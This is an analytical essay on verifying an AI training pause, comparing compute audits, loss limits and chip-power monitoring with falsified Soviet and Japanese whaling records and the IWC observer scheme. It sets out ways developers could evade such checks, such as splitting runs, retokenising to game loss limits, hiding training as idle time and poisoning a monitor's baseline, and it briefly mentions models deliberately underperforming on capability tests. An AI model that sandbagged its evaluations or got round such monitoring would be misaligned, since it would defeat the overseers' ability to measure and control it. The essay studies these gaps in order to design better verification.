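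But a limit that high might not stop much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less, including models that advanced the frontier. He credited many of the recent gains to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user pointed out that the figure includes the later stages of training and called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, neither Aguirre's cap nor one at 10^26 would have stopped most of Anthropic's releases this year.

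The same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes less strict over time. The Blue Whale Unit did not have this problem, because a blue whale yielded about as much oil in 1960 as in 1946. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) still prefer compute as the trigger, because regulators can measure it objectively and act on it before a dangerous ability appears. Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests to update the limit, so that an expert panel can lower the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less computation.

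Lowering the computation threshold makes cheating harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and asked which parts of enforcement would fail first as the computation needed for a violation shrank. They expect that inspectors could still watch known facilities and regulators could still track new chips from the factory, but that finding hidden facilities would become intractable because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Better algorithms may eventually leave no threshold that is both low enough to be safe and high enough to enforce.

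### Computation outside the main run

Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining, usually the first and longest, teaches the model to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to the results. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) says that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. He gives the example of a model called Beam, which its developer pretrained on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for under four weeks and then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. Reinforcement learning therefore used at least 63% of the chip time.

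A rule that covered only pretraining would miss the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues avoid this by limiting the total FLOP used in training. Inspectors would still have to recognise the later stages, which could be difficult because much of the computation in reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce practice attempts. From outside the chips, that could look a lot like serving customers, which every serious proposal permits.

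Serving customers can also overlap with capabilities work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a compute allocation disclosure, in which a developer regularly reports, perhaps every two weeks, how it divided its compute among different uses, and an outside auditor checks the report. They give a separate entry to customer traffic that the developer later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing it. They also count the developer's internal use of models as capabilities work when it supports experiments or training, because running the current model can help improve the next one.

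Splitting a run among several sites creates another gap. By the table's arithmetic, eight clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. Together they would cost about $4 million at the 2025 price, and none would exceed the 16-chip allowance on its own. The run would still be illegal, and slow connections between the sites would waste some of the computation. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 800 such clusters, which seems much harder to hide, so splitting is mainly a problem for agreements with very low limits.

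### Which research makes models more capable?

Unlike a FLOP limit, a rule about shares of compute has to define the type of work it covers. If a company may use only a fifth of its chips to make models more capable, someone has to decide which experiments count toward that fifth. Training models on human feedback, for example, is hard to classify. Safety researchers helped develop the method so that AI systems would do what people wanted, and it then made chatbots useful enough to sell.

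Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their definition covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They concede that they can't define the boundary precisely, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't greatly advance capabilities with compute outside the category. They also warn that staff can misclassify work without explicit deception, because they lean towards the label that leaves them more chips.

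In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition narrower than everything an AI company does. Counting everything would be easy to apply and hard to evade, but the narrower definition lets companies put their remaining compute into safety work. It also lets them sell access to outsiders, which spreads power and information. Westover and Sheffield would still rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research, though they ignore activities that use little compute. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if their definition proves too hard to apply.

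An exemption for safety research would resemble Japan's research permits if each developer could grant it to itself. The test the court applied in 2014 could carry over fairly well. An assessor could ask why a safety project needed thousands of chips, whether a smaller experiment would have answered the question, and what the team had published, without needing to know what the researchers secretly intended. But the court ruled nine years after JARPA II began, which would be far too late for a training pause. Safety work that really did need thousands of chips would also pass the test, even if it made models more capable.

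### OpenAI's proposal to limit text prediction

OpenAI suggested in November that developers limit a property of the model itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

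Pachocki's measure is how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.69 represents as much uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

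Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. A limit on loss is attractive because, unlike a limit on FLOP, it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve.

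They do bring developers to the limit sooner. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, a developer would cross Pachocki's whole range in about seven weeks.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's models GPT-4o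 and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argued that the number is easy to manipulate. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, developers can shift it by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) had already pointed out a related problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. A developer could cheat by doing the reverse. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69 per token on a text of 100 tokens, a total of 69. If the developer divided the same text into 77 longer tokens and the model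 predicted it equally well, the loss per token would be 0.90, well on the legal side of the limit.

Measuring loss per character would prevent that trick, but companies could still choose which text to measure it on. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two loss curves but not their levels. The 1946 Schedule, by contrast, required every country to use the same kind of tape measure.

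Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also replied that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Kaplan would rather track a capability score for the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies.

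Kaplan argues convincingly against using loss alone, though Pachocki had already allowed for other measurements. Kaplan's alternatives are closer to measuring the actual danger, but they look harder to verify. A developer could deliberately make a finished model score badly, and an estimate of how much AI has accelerated research would be easy to dispute.

### Broad rules with few exits

The whaling record shows that a rule can be too simple. The Blue Whale Unit failed to protect the species that most needed protection. An equivalent mistake for AI would be one large compute budget that a developer could spend on pretraining, reinforcement learning or automated research as it liked. Separate ceilings would prevent that, but every new category also gives developers something else to misreport, as the Soviet fleets misreported the sex of sperm whales. Two or three categories that an auditor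 can tell apart are probably better than ten that match the science more closely.

Exemptions call for more suspicion than limits do. A broad rule that covers some harmless work wastes chips and annoys companies, and if it is too burdensome, governments may refuse to sign it or may leave later. The parties can see those losses and correct them. A generous exemption for research or customer service lets a cheat disguise forbidden computation as exempt work, and the mistake may stay hidden until the model is finished. This favours counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, as Westover and Sheffield do. It also favours requiring the company to publish its code and results, a condition that Lifland and colleagues attach to their minimum share for safety research. Someone other than the company or government that wants to use an exemption should decide whether to grant it.

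## Checking declarations for falsification

Parties to an agreement report on their own activities, and someone has to decide whether to believe them. The IWC's scientists never saw most of the whales in the Soviet and Japanese catch reports, but they could check whether real whales and boats would produce such figures. By the mid-1960s, they had good reason to think the figures were unrealistic.

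### Whales of exactly the right length

A harpooner has to judge the length of a moving animal that is mostly under water. Even if he tries hard to respect a minimum length, some of his whales will be slightly too short, and an honest record will include them. In 1964 the IWC's Scientific Committee warned, as it had several times before, that the records often looked unnatural because "very many whales are reported at or just above the minimum lengths". The pattern was especially clear for sperm whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham recount that the committee concluded nobody was enforcing the limits.

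The following year the IWC acknowledged "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the size limit for sperm whales on a large scale, according to Clapham and Ivashchenko's *Stretching the truth* (2016). The IWC's report named no countries and did not describe the evidence. One sign of the violations was that Japan's fleets and some others produced rather little oil per sperm whale, which suggested that many of the animals were undersized.

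Lengths could also bunch at the limit for a fairly innocent reason. Whalers everywhere practised "stretching", adding a little to the recorded length of an undersized whale that the harpooner had misjudged, to avoid a penalty. A modest excess just above the minimum might reflect only stretching. To distinguish this from deliberate hunting of small whales, the scientists needed to know what an honest catch looked like, and in 1964 they had no reliable example.

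### Soviet figures that did not fall

Fisheries scientists often judge the state of a stock by the catch per unit of effort, for example the number of whales one catcher boat takes in a day. As whales become scarce, each boat has to search longer, so the figure falls. In the early 1960s the IWC asked three independent scientists, known as the Committee of Three, to assess the Antarctic stocks in this way.

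For the other countries, both the catch per unit of effort and the average length of the whales declined consistently. Sidney Holt, one of the three, later told Ivashchenko and Clapham that the Soviet figures were "all over the place". The committee could explain the oddities in other countries' data but not those in the Soviet data, so it left most of the Soviet catch and effort figures out of its analysis. Holt also remembered Alexei Solyanik, the Soviet fleet commander, advising him at an IWC meeting that the committee should not waste too much time trying to make sense of the Soviet data.

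The scatter probably comes from how the reports were edited. The officers who altered the data had to stay within a quota and account for the oil, and neither required reproducing the slow decline that honest fleets saw. A more careful forger could have copied that trend from other fleets' returns, so an auditor can't rely on this test to catch a competent cheat.

Leaving out the bad figures made sense for scientists estimating how many whales remained, but it was a poor response to a possible violation because the Soviet Union lost nothing when the committee ignored its numbers. The IWC did not pursue the discrepancy.

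Two small metal tags provided more direct evidence. Scientists fired tags into living whales and asked whalers to return any they found, with details of the catch. Soviet fleets returned two tags that had been fired into humpbacks but reported that one came from a sperm whale and the other from a fin whale. The biologist Chittleborough mentioned the case in 1965 without naming the country, and no investigation followed. Ivashchenko and Clapham suspect that the fleets returned the tags by mistake.

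Two tags are too few to show the scale of the cheating. A crew might also have matched a tag to the wrong carcass by mistake, but then its declared catch would have to include a humpback. The tags were still better evidence than the lengths in one respect, because an outsider had recorded the species before the whalers saw the animal. Even consistent editing of the ship's records could not make them agree with the outsider's.

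### Japanese lengths beside true Soviet ones

The accurate records that the scientists had lacked for comparison turned up in the Soviet archives. In some years, Soviet fleets had hunted the same species in the same waters as Japan's factory fleets, so decades later scientists could use the secret Soviet records to test the public records of Japan, which had also cheated.

For the Southern Hemisphere, Clapham and Ivashchenko used the records of one Soviet factory fleet, the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, which operated from 1960 to 1975. A biologist, D. Tormosov, had preserved its data on 23,938 sperm whales, 9,689 of them female. The table compares these females with those Japan reported to the IWC. The minimum legal length was 11.6 metres until 1972.

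| Length of female | Japan, 1960–71 (reported) | Soviet fleet, 1960–71 (true) | Japan, 1972–79 (reported) | Soviet fleet, 1972–75 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 11.0 m | 97 | 5,090 | 1,125 | 3,321 |
| 11.1–11.5 m | 16 | 293 | 388 | 661 |
| 11.6–12.0 m | 5,133 | 129 | 131 | 155 |
| Over 12.0 m | 553 | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| Total | 5,799 | 5,536 | 1,665 | 4,153 |

Before 1972, Japan reported catching 16 females in the half metre below the minimum legal length and 5,133 in the half metre above it. Those 5,133 made up 88.5% of all the females it reported. In the true Soviet catch, the number of females falls smoothly as length increases, with no visible change at the limit. Japan reported 98.1% of its females as being of legal length, compared with 2.8% in the true Soviet catch.

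A fleet that obeyed the rules would also have a high legal share, but Japan's is suspicious because legal females were so rare. If the Soviet catch was a fair sample of the females in those waters, Japanese harpooners would have had to pick their 5,686 legal ones out of about 200,000, almost without a mistake. The real proportion of large females was probably even lower, because Soviet crews had production targets and went after the biggest whales they could find.

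Japan's reported lengths for males also looked wrong. It reported 99.6% of its 10,479 males as legal, compared with 75.3% in the Soviet records. Large males are common near the ice, but Japan caught 3,660 of its males between 30° and 40° south, where family groups include many small, immature males. It reported all but 27 of those 3,660 as longer than 11.5 metres.

Geography doesn't explain the difference between the two countries' females, since both caught nearly all of them north of 50° south. But the comparison sets every Japanese factory fleet in the region against a single Soviet one and doesn't adjust for how many boats each side used. Clapham and Ivashchenko note that Japan reported 37 times as many legal females as the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* caught, but that ratio means little without the number of boats. The shape of the Japanese length distribution is much stronger evidence, because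 using more boats would not concentrate the catch in one half-metre band.

An earlier study of the North Pacific, *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015), did allow for effort. It used secret Soviet reports for 1968 and 1969, two years for which true lengths survive. Japan reported killing 1,568 female sperm whales, 1,525 of them (97.3%) of legal length. Soviet fleets killed 12,578, of which 824 (6.6%) were legal. The study measured each fleet's effort by multiplying its number of catcher boats by the number of days on which it caught sperm whales. Japanese boats supposedly took 0.53 legal females per boat per day in 1968 and 0.64 in 1969, while Soviet boats took 0.07 in both years.

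If Japanese crews had simply been more law-abiding, they would have passed over small females and should have caught fewer whales overall, not seven to nine times as many large females as crews that were shooting females of every size.

In August 1969, Japanese and Soviet fleets were hunting in the same part of the eastern North Pacific. On 14 days between 4 and 20 August, two Japanese fleets reported 461 females there, 454 of them legal. The Soviet fleet *Slava* took 250 females from 1 to 20 August, eight of them legal. Soviet scientists wrote that whales were scattered and skittish that year and that there were many days without a catch. Two other Soviet fleets had already hunted the area that summer. The Japanese fleets reported more legal females in those 14 days than three Soviet fleets caught in all of 1969.

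After 1972 the Japanese pattern disappeared in both oceans. In the Southern Hemisphere the share of females above 11.5 metres dropped from 98.1% to 9.1%, and in the North Pacific it was about 12% in 1973 and 1974. Both studies link the change to the foreign observers who boarded the fleets in 1972. But the IWC also lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres that year, so crews no longer had reason to record an 11-metre whale as 11.6 metres, and they could legally hunt many smaller ones. The drop would probably have happened without observers. It suggests that the old lengths were false, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to inspection.

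Ivashchenko and Clapham can't say when the falsification in the North Pacific began, since Japan reported only 50 females there from 1963 to 1965, when its fleets were hunting males farther north. They also don't know how the crews reconciled the inflated lengths with the amount of oil they actually produced. The biologist T. Kasuya, who worked on Japanese factory ships, told them that the reported numbers and sex were probably accurate but the lengths and reproductive status of females "certainly" were not. He also said that the fleets did not let biologists measure the whales.

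The problem went further at the coastal land stations. Kasuya's *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics* (1999) found their sperm whale figures unreliable in total number, length and sex ratio, by amounts that varied with the month, the year and the company. This variation rules out any simple correction, because knowing how much one company cheated in one year would not let a scientist correct the figures for another company or another year.

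Proving falsification can take decades. In the Japanese case, anyone who plotted the returns in 1964 could have seen the bunching, but nobody could rule out innocent explanations until someone else's archive made a comparison possible about fifty years later. An auditor checking a training pause would need, from the start, an honest record to compare declarations with.

### Disclosing how a developer uses its compute

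The most detailed plan for such a record is the compute allocation disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on something like it. Even a rule that isn't about compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model in its own research, requires somebody to check that the model isn't already running on an internal cluster. Lifland says the auditor must confirm that the company is using the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that it isn't using any other compute.

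About a week later, Dean and Larsen described how it might work. The company would first log every workload, meaning each separate job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the type of chip, the chip time used, the period, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry would also identify the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that it launched. For a model answering requests, the entry would record the model, the amount of text, and whether the text was later used in training. The company would also keep transcripts, except for customers whose terms forbid it to retain their data.

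These log entries would be similar to the whale passports on Soviet ships, which were accurate because the falsification came later. An auditor therefore needs the log as the machines first wrote it, before anyone in the company has a reason to alter it.

Next, the company would convert the time on different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. It would sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand, and estimate how much of its compute stood idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, an imaginary company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 2% on customer traffic that it later trains on. The rest goes to other customer traffic (19%), classifiers that watch for misuse (4%), other research (4%) and idle machines (7%). Under their proposed slowdown, the capabilities total would fall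 from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed compute would go to customers.

The company would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion rates between chips, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had not counted as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen want false disclosures to carry legal consequences. They would begin by making the disclosures part of the safety framework a company files under California's SB 53, and later move them into financial reports or put them under a dedicated law. They expect that chief executives and boards would then investigate their own staff before signing.

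That should help against a dishonest research team. It would have been useless against the Soviet Ministry of Fisheries, which compiled the false figures itself, and it would do little against a government that wanted its national champion to cheat.

Last, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of this scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to defeat it. They list seven kinds of attack, which broadly involve leaving work out of the log, describing it falsely, using somebody else's computers, or labeling capabilities research as something else. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

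Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems begin to improve one another very rapidly. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that hid that much extra research would be using 21%, which would weaken the cap but not make it useless. The minimum shares in the August proposal by Lifland and colleagues, however, leave only 5% for capabilities research, so hiding another 6% would more than double it. An error of that size would be far too large for Scher and colleagues' ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a company with 100,000 H100s could finish such a run in under four days on 6% of them.

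Lifland and colleagues propose making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, so that classifying it correctly matters less. A company that slipped in capabilities work would have to fund all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. They would start with a small minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if the company spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold particular details from publication, but the auditors would see the complete records.

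### Three hundred random checks

No auditor could examine every entry in a log that might run to millions, but a fairly small random sample would probably include a false entry unless false entries were very rare. If 1% of the logged workloads are false and the auditor checks 300, the chance that all 300 are honest is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry, and that chance barely depends on the total size of the log.

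That assumes the auditor recognises every false entry checked. If the auditor recognises only half of them, each check has a 0.5% chance of exposing one, and the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. A company that keeps cheating would face the same odds again two weeks later and would have only about a 5% chance of getting through both audits, but a single run that lasts a few days would have to get through only one.

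The 78% estimate may be too high because it assumes that the auditor's failures to spot false entries are independent. Suppose instead that the company disguises all its false entries in the same way, and that there is a 50% chance the auditor sees through all of them and a 50% chance the auditor sees through none. The chance of detection is then about 48%, and checking more entries in the same way could not raise it above 50%. Adding a different method of checking would help more than checking another 300 entries.

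The auditor also has to decide whether to sample entries or chip time. If one false entry out of 10,000 accounts for 5% of the compute, a random sample of 300 entries has only a 3% chance of including it. If the auditor instead picks 300 random hours of chip time and looks up the workload that each hour belongs to, the false entry is almost certain to come up. Splitting the job into thousands of small ones wouldn't help the company, since their combined share of the chip time would stay the same. Dean and Larsen weight projects this way to choose the 30 that a company must describe.

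If auditors sample by chip time, 300 checks give them a 95% chance of noticing misuse of 1% of the compute. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 1% is about 6 × 10^23 operations in two weeks, somewhat below the ban's threshold of 10^24. A company with ten times as many chips could exceed the threshold with the same 1%, so auditors would need bigger samples for bigger companies. A 95% chance of finding misuse of 0.1% would require about 3,000 checks.

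One false entry doesn't prove fraud, because any large log contains mistakes. It helps to check whom the mistakes favour. Honest clerks overstate the lengths of some whales and understate others, whereas nearly all the Japanese lengths were recorded as legal. If an auditor found 12 misclassified jobs and all of them made the company's capabilities research look smaller, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

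### Re-running the declared training

An auditor can check a declared training job by repeating part of it, which was never possible with a whale catch. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the model, each of which follows from the model's current state, the next batch of data, the code and some random numbers that the computer can record. Developers already save copies of the model at intervals in case a machine fails. An auditor could start from one saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data up to the next one, and compare the result with that next copy. If they match, the company almost certainly did that part of the training as it said.

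The company must not know in advance which part the auditor will pick, and must not be able to change the records afterwards. It could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each record when the machines create it. This is a short code calculated from the file, which reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different code. On a Soviet factory ship, the equivalent would have been to lodge a sealed copy of each day's whale passports with a neutral party before the officers could falsify them. The crew could still have put false figures in the passports from the start, but the fleet would then have lost the accurate records it used to measure its own production.

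MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft from the institute behind Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, develops this idea into a system for rival governments. Devices on the network cables would capture evidence of what the chips were doing and store it in a fixed record. Powerful computers in a facility with no outside connections would later re-run random samples from these records. Neither government would have to trust the other's chips, and the devices that both must trust would do only simple jobs, such as calculating fingerprints, comparing results and controlling what information leaves the building. If the mathematics matures, zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it) might replace the sealed facility.

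Re-running the same calculation on different chips can give slightly different answers, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance, which a cheat could try to exploit. Reinforcement learning is harder to check than pretraining, because the auditor would also have to reproduce the model's practice attempts. A match proves only that the run took place as declared, and somebody must still decide whether that run was allowed.

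A complete halt to training would be easier to check than limited training. If the chips may only run approved models, the auditor can rerun a sample of the recorded requests on the same models and see whether the answers agree. Lui (2026) says in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking limited training is arguably more demanding, but has the advantage of letting some training continue. *AI 2040* recommends starting with the easier task and adding verified training later. Lui warns against putting all or most of the effort into the first stage, which seems right, since governments would be less willing to accept a pause that can't be relaxed safely.

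Assessments differ on how close these methods are to use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify already or in the near future. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, judges that the tools aren't ready to deploy. He thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on. David's view fits the state of the proposals better, because counting chips is feasible now but the schemes for checking what the chips do are still mostly drafts.

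### Evidence from outside the log

The whaling scientists' three tests all have possible counterparts in AI, though they don't transfer equally well. The weakest is bunching at the limit. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* examines how developers might split or modify workloads to avoid regulation, and how cloud providers could notice. Auditors could plot the sizes of declared runs and look for a cluster just below the threshold. But unlike a whaler, who can't set the size of a whale, a developer chooses the size of a run in advance, so honest developers would also stop just short of the limit. Bunching would therefore be little more than a reason to check whether several declared runs are parts of one larger run.

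The counterpart of catch per unit of effort would be how much a company's models improve per unit of declared research compute. If every developer cut its research compute to 20% and all but one slowed down, auditors should ask that one how it had kept going. Lifland and colleagues already want auditors to measure the abilities of internal models to see whether the limits are working. They think that if a developer made its models do badly on the tests, auditors could often catch it by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research.

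An unusually fast developer might also have better algorithms. OpenAI's progress in pretraining sped up sharply in early 2026, when there was no limit to evade. The Committee of Three could compare fleets because they all hunted the same whales with similar boats, whereas AI companies keep their methods secret from one another. So a company that improves too quickly deserves a closer audit, but speed alone would be poor grounds for an accusation.

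The tags may be the most useful example to follow. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to train on their customers' conversations. To test that promise, auditors could pose as customers and plant invented facts in their requests, such as the name of a river that doesn't exist. If a later model produced that name, it would suggest that the company had broken its promise. As with the tags, the auditor would have created the evidence before the company could edit anything. Failing to find the planted facts wouldn't prove that the company had complied, because it might have filtered them out or the model might not have retained them.

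Auditors can also monitor the electric current that chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around the power supply of a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI work) and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He then fitted a statistical model only to idling and inference, the permitted activities, so that it would flag anything that looked different. This matters because an auditor can't collect examples of every trick in advance. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training under five different disguises. When training alternated with inference on the same chip, the model detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

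The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. That is excellent for one chip, but if the rate held across a data centre of 100,000 chips, it would mean about 270,000 false alarms a day. A real system would have to combine signals from many chips or wait for alarms that persist, and either approach would make it somewhat less sensitive. Kimpson also devised the five disguises himself, and a government with a year to prepare might devise others.

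His most worrying result is that if the operator secretly ran training while the baseline of permitted work was being recorded, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal. It then missed hidden training while raising no alarms about honest work. An incomplete recording was easier to notice because it caused false alarms. Without any examples of idling, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. To prevent tampering, auditors would have to supply the sample workloads themselves or supervise the recording closely enough to know what the chip was doing.

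### Work that never reached the log

An auditor who samples entries from a log cannot detect work that the company never entered in it, however many entries the auditor checks. In the 1966–67 season, the *Sovetskaya Ukraina*'s report left out 2,400 whales. An inspector who checked every whale in the report without error could have found some with the wrong species or length, but would not have found the missing ones. The percentages for 300 checks therefore apply only to false entries.

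At a known data centre, auditors can catch some omissions by adding up the chip time in the log. Over two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million hours, all of which the log has to account for. A company that left out a training run would have to record those hours as something else, and it might list them as idle because idle chips produce no output for auditors to re-run. If the 7% listed as idle in Dean and Larsen's example were really training, a company with 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in two weeks, four times Scher and colleagues' limit. Electrical measurements would be more useful here than any amount of sampling, because a chip draws more current when training than when idle. But chips at a site unknown to the auditors would not be included in the 33.6 million hours, so the log would balance without them.

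## Placing inspectors on site

A foreign inspector on the factory ship *Sovetskaya Ukraina* in 1966 could have seen whales that the ship caught but did not report. Norway had proposed putting such inspectors on factory ships in 1954. The IWC eventually adopted the idea as the International Observer Scheme, but observers did not start work until 1972, and some of them helped the crews cheat.

### From Norway's proposal to the first observers

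Norway raised the idea of observers at the IWC's 1954 meeting, but procedural rules kept it off the formal agenda until 1957. Norway and the Netherlands then left the convention for a few years, and the Soviet Union declined to join talks about observers, arguing that a scheme would be "valueless" while any country whaling in the Antarctic remained outside the convention. When five governments agreed on shares of the Antarctic catch in June 1962, the Soviet delegation said that discussion would not be useful until all five had ratified the deal, which took another year. Alexander Ishkov, the fisheries minister, had also said that observers on Soviet ships should come only from communist countries. Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstruct this history mainly from the IWC's own reports.

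The five governments signed the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships* in London in October 1963. The scheme could start only when all five had notified their acceptance, and it would end with the 1962 deal on shares, so any one of them could prevent it by delaying. The Soviet government wanted a new division of the catch before it would accept observers. Japan, which had bought foreign fleets largely for their shares, refused to discuss a new division until everyone had accepted the observer rules and the next season's limit. In 1965 the Soviet delegates said they favoured the scheme, provided that it also covered land stations and that the shares changed. The agreement expired after the 1965–66 season without coming into operation.

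In the 1964–65 season alone, while these talks went on, the four Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 1,018 blue whales, 4,489 humpbacks and 350 right whales, all protected species.

The IWC started again with a working group in 1966. Its members disagreed about whether one scheme should cover both ships and land stations, and then spent four more years amending the Schedule. They accepted the scheme in 1971. Canada, Iceland and Norway made a separate agreement for their own coasts, the *International Observer Scheme For Land-Based Whaling Stations In The North Atlantic Area* (1972).

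Several of the Soviet conditions were reasonable on their own. It would have been unfair to inspect some countries' fleets while others whaled freely, and Japan's land stations did turn out to be falsifying their catch figures. But the Soviets tended to add a new condition once the other countries had met the last one.

A secret report from the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet's 1961–62 season shows what the Soviet industry stood to lose from foreign inspection. The fleet's scientists expected international control "in the very near future". They repeated the estimate that officials had heard in Moscow that September, that 60% of the Antarctic kills were illegal. They wrote that foreign inspection would remove all of these from the catch, and that humpbacks would disappear from it completely. Humpbacks made up 2,176 (43%) of the 5,046 whales the fleet killed that season.

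The scientists did not factor deceiving the observers into their forecast. This is some of the best evidence that inspection deters cheating, because they were writing for their own superiors and had no reason to flatter the IWC.

Negotiators of a training pause could avoid the trap of 1963 by starting inspections on a fixed date between whichever parties have accepted them. They could also keep inspections separate from bargaining over how much compute each country may use. A government might still refuse to admit inspectors before its main rival does, but the two could then open their data centres on the same day without waiting for everyone else.

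### Vodka and whale meat

In June 1972 a British minister, Anthony Stodart, told Parliament that the observer scheme was now "providing an independent check on national inspection and enforcement" (Hansard, 1972). That same year, a crew member on a Soviet ship in the North Pacific held a small party for his absent wife's birthday. The important guest was the Japanese observer, and while he drank vodka, the crew hauled a blue whale on deck and cut it up.

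Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, drawing on Ivashchenko and Clapham's research, describes how Soviet crews hid illegal catches from the observer. When a catcher boat killed a forbidden whale, it radioed the factory ship so that the crew had time to distract him. Ivashchenko says they needed him away from the deck for only half an hour. Soviet fleets killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

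The observer also had to oversee operations 24 hours a day by himself. The Schedule required at least two national inspectors per ship for that reason. According to Ivashchenko and colleagues, the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* could process up to 200 small sperm whales in a day, or about one every seven minutes. At that rate, an observer who slept for eight hours could have missed more than 60 of them.

Some observers knowingly let crews record three undersized whales as two larger ones, a trick managers on the *Dalniy Vostok* had used before. Clapham told Hakai that the crew would answer "3-2" when the observer asked for the score, as if at a football match.

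Yuri Mikhalev, the biologist who had once complained to Ishkov, and two colleagues described the later cheating in a 2009 paper for the IWC's scientists. Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues, in *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, summarise that paper's evidence that illegal whaling and false reporting went on well after 1972, with the complicity of the international inspectors. Ivashchenko and Clapham say the falsification lasted a few more years on at least some fleets.

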